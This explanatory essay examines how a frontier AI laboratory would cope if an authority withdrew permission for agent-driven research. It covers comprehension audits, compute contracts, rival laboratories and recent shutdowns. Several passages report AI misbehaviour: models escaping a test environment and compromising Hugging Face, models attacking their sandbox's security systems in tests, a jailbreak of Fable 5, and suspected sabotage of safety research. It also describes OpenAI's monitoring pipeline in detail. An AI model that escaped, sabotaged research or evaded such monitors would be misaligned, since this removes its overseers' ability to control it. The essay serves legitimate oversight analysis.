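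The paper points out that academic publishing relies on authors to check their work before reviewers do. When agents produce more than their supervisor can read, that first check is missing, and extra reviewers can't replace it.

A computer can verify some of the agents' proofs step by step, so a person only has to check that each theorem is stated as intended. Experiments on AI models can't be verified this way, because their results depend on the data, the settings and the scoring code. A scoring program like the one in the fictional example can produce a convincing number for a run that never finished.

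Unread results are easier to deal with than unread infrastructure, because staff can repeat a small experiment by hand and discard results that don't matter. They could not repeat everything that agents had run, so they would need to know which results later decisions relied on. People may well still know this. *Atria Dawn* (2026) analyses 769 task records from the development of an AI model of the same name. Agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, but people made most of the final decisions. Someone who chose between two experiments probably remembers why, even without having read the code for either. Participants also judged that about a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks would have been infeasible without AI, given the same scope and resources.

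### The claim that Claude's code is as good as a person's

Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. They expected it to be strictly better within the year. If they are right, taking over a program from Claude might seem no harder than taking over a colleague's.

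The claim rests on the judgement of people who work for Anthropic, Claude's maker. The company has published one related measurement, on its automated reviewer. It reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. This is a useful gain, since the checks in place at the time had missed those bugs, but it does not measure whether Claude's code is easy for a person to follow.

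Other evidence is mixed. He and colleagues cite studies in which AI-written code was more complex, needed rewriting more often or left developers with a weaker understanding of it. They also cite *Echoes of AI*, a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help. *Echoes of AI* found that this help had not made the code harder to maintain. This is the most encouraging result for a rollback, because the experiment tested whether one person can continue another's AI-assisted work. However, people had co-written the code, so the result may not apply to code that agents produced alone.

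Newer models may also be getting worse in this respect. In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a modified version of the Python programming language without supervision. It ran for 35 hours, used about 4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and delivered nothing of value. Astra often avoided the normal editing tool and instead wrote dense, throwaway scripts to cut and splice text in files. One script altered at least five files, including part of Python's compiler and a test. Ronacher saw the same habits in everyday work with Astra, but was not used to seeing them in earlier OpenAI models. Ronacher suspects that training rewards models for finishing long tasks without penalising them much for ugly code.

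One programmer's experience with one model can't refute a judgement about another company's code, but it is a reason to doubt that agents' logs would make up for missing knowledge. It is hard to tell from a log full of such scripts why anything changed.

Claude's ordinary code is plausibly about as good as human code, but engineers would still find it hard to take over. By spring 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If its quality hasn't changed, each day's code contains about eight times as many faults and takes eight times as long to read. A colleague can also explain an odd decision in their own code in two minutes, but nobody could ask Claude after a full rollback.

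### The comprehension audit

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, oral examinations that test how much a laboratory's staff understand without AI help. They prefer outside auditors who work inside the laboratory for months and know the field as well as its staff do, though a company could begin with its own auditors.

Auditors examine a "contribution", such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to how the laboratory trains its models. A single contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result answers for all of it, regardless of how much agents did. The auditors study the code and records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that staff have little time to prepare. During the meeting, which might last 90 minutes, staff may use AI tools to find and display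 material but not to analyse it or compose answers.

The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves (including when it fails), and the process that led to the decisions. It needs only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. The team passes or fails as a whole, and each important aspect needs only one member who can answer questions about it.

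A team passes if it adequately understands everything the auditors examine. It passes conditionally, with a deadline for improvement, if its understanding falls short only in a less important part. It fails if it lacks a critical piece of knowledge or has a generally weak understanding of something important. The team with the scoring program fails because its lead gave a wrong answer about the part that decides which models other teams receive. A team does not fail for a scientific misjudgement if the people who made it can explain what they did.

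After a failure, development of the contribution stops. The laboratory must also pause the release of every system that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has filled the gap. An executive becomes responsible for meeting the deadline. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it must withdraw the affected versions of the software and adopt extra safeguards. It also loses its permission to release anything, though it may continue to use agents.

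That penalty would matter most for programs that other teams have built on, but it would also be hardest to carry out for them, because withdrawing such a program is the unsafe removal described earlier. Auditors therefore have to check a contribution before much else depends on it.

Audits have to work by sampling. If a fraction *f* of a laboratory's contributions would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure among *n* randomly chosen contributions is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits find a failure more than 99% of the time. If only one in twenty would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach 99%.

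| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues expect two full-time auditors to complete about two audits a week, so 17 audits would take them two months and 90 would take most of a year. Auditors can find failures faster by targeting teams whose output has risen sharply or whose reviews have become sparser, but the results won't represent the whole laboratory. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but they may not be if auditors examine several pieces of work by the same team.

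A laboratory could pass every random audit even if some of its contributions would fail one. If 16% would fail, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing 17 random audits in a row. An authority that made audits a condition of renewal would probably catch widespread ignorance, but it could easily miss a single unread program on which everything else depends. It would do better to examine every one of the most important systems.

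The audit also measures something slightly different from what a rollback needs. It tests whether people understood the work when they approved it, so a team that has only just studied its code may fail, even though learning late is just as useful for a rollback. A team could also pass because one member understands everything, and then lose that person. Bodkin and colleagues suggest allowing about two months for the rest of a team to relearn an important system after an expert leaves. Explaining a program is easier than repairing it under pressure, so a pass doesn't guarantee that the team could manage alone.

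No laboratory appears to have tried the procedure, and its authors describe their grading rules as immature. They propose a pilot of about 22 audits over three months, which they estimate would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. A company with thousands of employees could easily spare that time, but persuading it to accept a binding pause would be much harder.

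### Whether an older model could explain the code

A laboratory might reply that unread code blocks only the deepest rollback, because its fallback model, if the authority allows one, can read the code and explain it to people. This is a good argument, since agents write in ordinary programming languages and following a program is usually easier than writing it. A model from a year ago could probably find the median rule in the scoring program within minutes. Claude's method for diagnosing the crashing training jobs, for instance, did not depend on having written the software.

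The reply may not hold for code written by the newest models. Roon's remark is about Astra reading its own work, and Ronacher noticed a clear break between Astra and its predecessors. Neither tested whether an older model could follow Astra's work, and no one else seems to have published such a test. A laboratory could run one in a few days by planting faults in recent code and asking the fallback model to find them.

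Mistaken explanations are a smaller problem than they appear because engineers can test them. If a model described the scoring program as confidently and wrongly as the fictional team lead did, an engineer could stop a run early and see what score it gets. Deliberate sabotage is harder to deal with. If the authority has refused permission because it suspects that the newest model hid something in the code, the older model has to find what a more capable one tried to conceal. The two models may also share blind spots, a problem that *Atria Dawn* raises about agents in general.

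An older fallback model could help to answer the objection that nobody understands the research, but only by teaching staff how their systems work. Once staff could pass an examination on those systems without the model, they could return to unaided work. That would probably take months for a laboratory's main systems, and agents would have to add new code more slowly than people learned the existing code.

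## Contracts, revenue and safety work that depend on the agents' output

A laboratory still has to pay its bills while it spends months relearning its own systems. Anthropic has promised computing suppliers enormous sums because it expects better models to keep increasing its revenue. A laboratory in that position might be unable to afford a slowdown even if it had capable staff and readable code. Some of its safety work would also stop, because agents now do part of it.

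### Computing bills that do not shrink with use

Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, listed about $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments in an amended prospectus dated November 2, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $276.2 billion. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains how Anthropic could leave those contracts and describes more flexible ones with SpaceX.

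| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
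| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. A refused authorization is not a breach by the supplier, so under the published terms it would not release Anthropic from any of the three minimums.

The $895.4 billion total overstates what Anthropic would owe after a refusal. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of it either depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, such as finding finance or premises, or belongs to contracts that can end early. But this flexibility helps little in the first year, because only about $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due by the end of September 2027 falls into either category.

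The published terms of these contracts cover capacity and payment, not how Anthropic does its research. The contracts are connected to agents indirectly. Anthropic needs revenue to pay its suppliers, it needs competitive models to keep that revenue, and it increasingly uses agents to develop those models.

A rollback would also free some computing, because the agents and the experiments they run both use it. Anthropic could use that capacity to serve existing models to customers. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. The freed capacity could replace some of this short-term computing.

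### What customers, lenders and shareholders expect

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less with it than it has committed to spend on computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. It now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which would make its income steadier during a slowdown. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments.

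Slower growth could also make borrowing harder. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further financing, but it can defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent, with the interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. A debt on those terms doubles in about eight years. A further $15 billion from Amazon depends on computing capacity, so slower research would not directly block it.

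Shareholders have less formal power than lenders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people it affects and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust can elect a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore could not outvote a board that accepted a rollback. But they could sell their shares and decline to buy more when the company next needed money.

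Automated research is part of what Anthropic is selling to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI develops better AI, and takes the company to be telling investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. On that reading, a long refusal to permit automated research would threaten the business plan as well as delay the next model.

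Anthropic warns investors about relying on its own models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company says its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". Anthropic says misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended, could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

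Anthropic also warns that governments may interrupt its business. In June, export restrictions from the US Commerce Department led it to withdraw its two most advanced models. The government later lifted the restrictions, but Anthropic told investors that similar actions could recur and could damage its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Refusing permission for automated research would disrupt customers less at first, because existing models could stay on sale. Investors who had read these warnings could hardly call an intervention unforeseeable, but suppliers would still expect to be paid.

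### An illustrative budget

How long a laboratory can withstand slower research depends on its reserves and on how fast customers leave. A hypothetical laboratory, with numbers close to Anthropic's, earns $6 billion a month and spends $5 billion on computing that it cannot cancel and $1 billion on everything else, so it breaks even. After its authorization ends, its models improve too slowly to keep all its customers, and revenue falls by a fixed percentage each month. The laboratory covers the shortfall from its reserves.

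If *R* is the starting monthly revenue, *C* the monthly cost and *d* the monthly fall, the total shortfall after *T* months is:

*C* × *T* − *R* × [(1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² + … + (1 − *d*)^*T*]

If revenue falls 5% a month, the laboratory is $0.3 billion short in the first month and about $2.8 billion short in the twelfth. By the end of that month, it has spent $19.6 billion of its reserves. The table shows how many full months different levels of reserves would last.

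| Monthly fall in revenue | $30 billion in reserve | $60 billion in reserve | $120 billion in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23 months | 34 months | 51 months |
| 5% | 15 months | 23 months | 36 months |
| 10% | 11 months | 17 months | 28 months |

Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so the last column is closest to its position.

The rates of decline are guesses, since no frontier laboratory appears to have gone long enough without a new model for anyone to measure one. Anthropic's third quarter offers a hint. Mowshowitz thinks the company had a rough patch, when people disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic also returned to an operating loss. Yet its revenue rose by about 47% on the previous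 quarter. Customers evidently do not all leave as soon as a rival has a better model, although demand for AI was growing fast and Anthropic was still releasing models.

The example assumes, optimistically, that computing payments stay level. Cape Fear Advisors report that one table in Anthropic's filing shows longer-term commitments rising from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028. If the invented laboratory's computing bill also rose by half after a year, a reserve of $120 billion would last 27 months instead of 36 at a 5% monthly fall. Flexible contracts would make the reserve last longer. It would last 43 months if the bill stayed level and the laboratory could cancel $1 billion a month of computing on three months' notice.

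A rich laboratory could therefore probably survive a refusal of a year or two, and one with a quarter of those reserves might last about a year. Both would come under financial pressure much earlier. Five sixths of the invented laboratory's costs are computing payments that it cannot cut, so it could save only on the remaining sixth, which includes salaries. It might dismiss the people it needs for work without the agents to pay for computers it is barely using.

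### The argument from rivals

Revenue would fall fastest if customers could switch to a rival whose agents were still working. Laboratories also cite rivals as a public safety concern. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory could start immediately but would achieve much less than a coordinated one, because it would mainly change who leads. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone could be less safe. When Anthropic loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026).

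Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion. Scientific American reports that the company called for a coordinated pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and that some sceptics regard such announcements as business strategy. The argument could still be right, but it tends to conflate harm to the laboratory with harm to the public. A laboratory always loses something when a rival overtakes it, but the public loses only if the new leader is more dangerous than the old one or the race becomes more reckless.

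The authority's reason for refusing also matters. If automated research is dangerous wherever it happens, stopping one laboratory leaves most of the danger in place. But if the authority suspects that one laboratory's model is sabotaging its research, stopping that laboratory addresses the problem even if every rival continues.

Laboratories sometimes slow down alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI paused some training in August, a few days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares at the time. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Slowing down may help a laboratory keep its staff, even as it risks losing customers. Freedman also expected market pressure to help determine how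 long such efforts last.

A refusal that bound every laboratory in a country would remove most of the competitive disadvantage at home. No domestic rival could pull ahead, and customers would have fewer places to go, so the invented laboratory might fall in the 2% row of the table instead of the 10% row. It would also matter little whether rivals were willing to slow down voluntarily, which one sceptic quoted by Scientific American thought Elon Musk would never do. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, though it thinks a meaningful pause has to include laboratories in several countries.

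Foreign laboratories would keep working and might catch up. If a foreign laboratory needs *L* months to reach the point where domestic laboratories are now, and the refusal slows domestic research to a fraction *s* of the foreign pace, a rough estimate is that the foreign laboratory draws level after *L* / (1 − *s*) months. A six-month lead would last a year if domestic research ran at half the foreign pace, and eight months if it ran at a quarter. A quarter is roughly what Anthropic's researchers would expect if their estimate of a fourfold gain from AI is right.

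This probably overstates the danger, because a foreign laboratory that learns from the leaders' models and publications would have less to learn from. Still, the lead shrinks further the longer a refusal lasts. In the half-pace case, a three-month refusal uses up a quarter of the lead and a one-year refusal uses up all of it. A country with no lead would fall behind immediately.

An international agreement could address the remaining competitive disadvantage, but it would be difficult to verify. As Anthropic notes, training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Until they do, a national authority can prevent a pause from putting one of its own laboratories behind another, but has to accept some disadvantage against foreign laboratories.

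### Monitoring and security that run on the same models

Withdrawing the agents could also weaken the work meant to keep AI research safe. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then expanded its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

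The monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They send possible problems to automated investigators, which become more sophisticated and use more computing as a case escalates. The investigators check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

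OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, the requirement also covers any other use with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that the monitored models use to produce their output (inference), though this varies widely between workloads.

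People could not do this monitoring by hand, since no team can read every token. But much of it is needed only because there are agents to monitor, so if an authority withdrew all of them, that part of the 20% would no longer be necessary. A shallow rollback is harder, because some agents would keep working and would still need monitoring. The classifiers are not agents in the sense used here, but the investigators probably are, because they follow a case through many steps. An order that withdrew the newest model without exception might therefore remove the investigators while leaving older agents at work. An older model might investigate adequately, since the agents it monitored would be weaker too, but the laboratory would need to have tested this beforehand.

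AI work on security against outsiders is harder to give up. OpenAI is investing in models that continuously test its defences with simulated attacks, and it expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". If that forecast, made in August, comes true, a full rollback would leave human defenders facing attackers who still had AI. The laboratory would still hold the same valuable model, so an authority that refused permission because the model was dangerous could make that model easier to steal.

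Code review falls between these two cases. Anthropic's automated reviewer checks code that agents mostly produce, so it would have much less to check after a full rollback. However, old faults would remain in the code, and people would be changing systems they did not know well, so an automated reviewer might be more valuable in those months than before.

### Alignment research done by agents

Laboratories are also beginning to use agents for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic's experiment from April 2026, in which Claude agents worked on the problem of supervising a strong model with a weaker one, is the clearest example of what a laboratory could lose. Its score is the fraction of a gap that a method closes:

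(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, the two human researchers' score of 23% would mean a result of 64.6%, and the agents' score of 97% would mean a result of 79.4%.

Nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings through a common forum, according to The Next Web. They ran for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or a little over $22 an hour. The two researchers had about a week, or roughly 80 hours between them if they kept normal hours. Because the agents had about ten times as long, the comparison does not show how people would have done with equal time. This limitation hardly matters for a rollback, because a laboratory without agents would need one person for about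 20 weeks to put in the same number of hours, at far greater cost.

The limits of the result matter more. It did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and it depended on a scoring rubric that people had written. A clear score lets agents try hundreds of variations and keep the best, but much of alignment research has no such score. For example, nobody can easily measure whether a model is hiding its objectives. Withdrawing agents would therefore hurt most on problems that people can already score, and less on deciding what to measure.

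A misaligned model could also undermine the safety research it carries out, a possibility Anthropic has raised with its investors. If an authority has refused permission because it distrusts a model, it has good reason to distrust that model's alignment results too. The lost research would then be worth less than its volume suggests, at least until people or a more trusted model had checked it.

### An exemption for safety work

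One compromise is to refuse permission for capability research, which makes models more powerful, but let agents continue safety work. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in August. When it moved its Astra research into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment work and kept a significant number of other workloads on hold. A laboratory can evidently sort its projects by purpose, at least roughly.

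In OpenAI's case, though, a misleading label would only have moved a project up the queue. After a refusal, the label would decide whether agents could do the work at all, so researchers would have a much stronger reason to describe their projects as safety work. Many could do so honestly. A method that lets a weak supervisor get nearly full performance out of a strong model is useful for alignment, but it can also be used to train a more capable model. OpenAI counts better reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, as part of its alignment work. A reward model that stops a coding model from cheating on its tests also makes that model a better programmer.

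Moving staff would be harder to object to, because it breaks no rule and mislabels nothing. Suppose a laboratory has 200 researchers, 50 of whom work on safety. If agents may do only safety work, the laboratory can give them most of it and move the 50 people to capability research, raising the number there from 150 to 200. The exemption would then have increased the capability research done without agents by a third.

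A laboratory could even cite the exemption as a reason to build its next model. OpenAI wants its safeguards to grow stronger as its models become more capable, and a laboratory could argue that it needs a more capable model to defend itself against its rivals' models. The laboratory may be sincere, but accepting its argument would allow the work that the refusal was meant to stop.

A limit on computing would slow capability research under the exemption without ending it. A budget of $10 million would cover more than 500 experiments like Anthropic's, at $18,000 each, and is a small fraction of the billions that laboratories spend on computing. An authority could therefore allow many small alignment studies without allowing a large training run. But small experiments can also show how to train models more efficiently, so some capability research would continue.

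Exempting particular activities would be safer than exempting anything with a safety purpose. An authority could exempt security and monitoring with fairly little risk, because they protect existing systems and the laboratory does not have to feed their results into a new model. Alignment research is harder to exempt safely, because its results are useful mainly when a laboratory uses them to train a model. The authority could let agents continue this research on small models but keep the results out of larger training runs until it restored permission, though this would also delay real safety improvements.

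The reason for the refusal should determine the conditions on exempt work. If the authority suspects the newest model of sabotage, security and monitoring are the riskiest jobs to leave to that model, and only a fallback model should do them. If the authority is worried that people no longer understand the research, staff responsible for the exempt projects should have to pass comprehension audits. Otherwise the safety teams would go on losing the skill to work without agents while everyone else at the laboratory was recovering it.

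## What happened when access was cut or training was stopped

No authority has yet made a leading laboratory work without agents, so the evidence comes from smaller interruptions. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models, and during July and August OpenAI stopped or delayed parts of its own research. Among customers, Italian users lost access to ChatGPT in 2023, and the US military spent much of 2026 removing Claude. Where another capable model was ready, the stop took effect almost at once. But the military had no approved alternative on its classified networks when it was ordered to remove Claude, and it kept using the model for about seven months.

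### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, three days after the company released both models. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive computer security work.

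Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 am, about seven hours after the letter arrived. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against the controls, according to Fortune (2026).

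All Anthropic's other models kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable one still on general sale. Outlook Business reports that early users also kept Mythos Preview, the April model Anthropic had offered to about 200 organisations. Customers therefore went back to the models they had used the week before. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, where companies had hoped for wider access to the new models.

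The interruption lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, on June 30 it withdrew the controls, and on July 1 Anthropic restored access. The dispute had begun when Amazon researchers reported a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, technical staff to work beside government evaluators, and computing power for government tests.

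It is hard to tell which of these persuaded the department. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, referred only to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear what specific changes or assurances had led to the decision. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. If so, the original danger was small, and the department may have lifted the restrictions as much because its order was hasty as because the problem had been fixed.

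After the order ended, customers regained most but not all of what they had lost. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic does not appear to have published anything about the effect on its own research, the effect that matters most for an authorization. Some effect is likely, because the order covered foreign employees, and Outlook Business cites reports that some of them lost access. Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that foreigners work on the most advanced models at every major laboratory, and thought such a rule might make developing these models illegal. But an employer knows its employees' citizenship far better than its customers', so Anthropic could have let its American researchers keep using the new models,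 though it has not said whether it did.

Two indirect signs suggest that any damage was limited. Anthropic trained and tested the new classifier during the 18 days, so at least some development continued. Claude also led far more of the company's research in August than in March, although those figures would not show a dip in June. Neither sign shows whether particular experiments stopped or how much time foreign researchers lost.

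Losing a three-day-old product for less than three weeks also seems to have done little commercial damage. In FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), a forecaster judged that the ban barely changed Anthropic's most likely valuation, about $1.1 trillion, though it made very bad outcomes more likely until the government lifted it. Anthropic's revenue still grew rapidly in the quarter that began on the day access returned.

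### OpenAI's slowdown in July and August

After the security incident it disclosed in July, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. No government had ordered it to do so. Of these cases, this came closest to taking agents out of research, because an agent that cannot run code cannot carry out an experiment. OpenAI says it restored a more limited and secure way of executing code "fairly quickly", but does not say how many days it took.

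OpenAI then reviewed its research workloads, such as training runs and evaluations, to decide which could safely resume. Workloads that ran model-written code needed stronger isolation. Riskier ones also needed network controls strict enough to stop an intruder who took over one service from using it to reach the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the standing privileges that programs held. Some work restarted under the new controls, while other work had to wait until engineers had changed it.

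OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. Then, on the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Under its safety framework, a model has such capabilities if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing down a model because of its cyber capabilities.

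Much research continued. Smaller training runs went ahead, some Astra work already met the new requirements, and experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August. But OpenAI acknowledges that the security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

These two facts are compatible because researchers waiting for one very large run can fill their time with hundreds of small experiments, each of which adds as much to the experiment count as the large run would have. OpenAI has not given a figure for the money or weeks of progress lost. If the large run was as important as its size suggests, the delay could have mattered a great deal even though researchers were as busy as ever.

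The largest run was still on hold on August 18, when OpenAI said it would first use smaller training runs and evaluations to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, explained only that the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. It did not describe a test the run had to pass, or the results of the smaller runs that were supposed to inform the decision. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

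The company did publish tests of Astra itself. In one, it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In another, Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer that had just refused to let it take an action. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI presented them as evidence that Astra was ready for release, while the run on hold was for later versions, which might behave differently.

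OpenAI therefore decided when to stop, what had to change and whether the changes were enough. Outsiders can't check whether the evidence justified restarting on August 28, or whether the company would have waited another month if the tests had gone badly. The episode does show that a laboratory in close competition can pause its most important training run for weeks and still prepare a major release. On September 1, OpenAI was planning to release Astra soon.

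The episode is weaker evidence about dependence, because rebuilding the research environment took what OpenAI calls substantial engineering work, and OpenAI has not said how much of it agents did. Rewriting a training program for a more secure cluster is much easier for engineers who can ask an agent to do it than for those who have to read the program first.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

The Italian ban is the oldest of the four cases and the only one in which economists measured what people produced. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from April 1, 2023, because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. During the ban, Italian programmers could still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type. They could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual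 private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Google searches for VPNs jumped within days, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, studied the ban using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italian users with users in nearby countries:

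effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's two versions of their study of Italy's ChatGPT ban reached quite different conclusions. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used data on more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure refers to a single measure, the chance that a user published a new software release on a given day, and only to users who listed an employer or other organisation. The chance averaged 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same users' activity showed no significant fall, and users who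 listed no organisation were unaffected. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought people had probably lost time looking for ways round the ban.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that version with a larger study. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before the ban and four after it. This time there was no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users (those whose accounts dated from 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. On an average day, 2.0% of experienced users closed at least one issue (a reported bug or request). The ban lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points, although the statistical evidence for this estimate is weak.

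The second version is more reliable because it covers more people and uses broader measures. One possible explanation for the odd result about beginners is that ChatGPT often gave them faulty code and they could not spot the errors. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. They also mention that the chatbot may have been a distraction.

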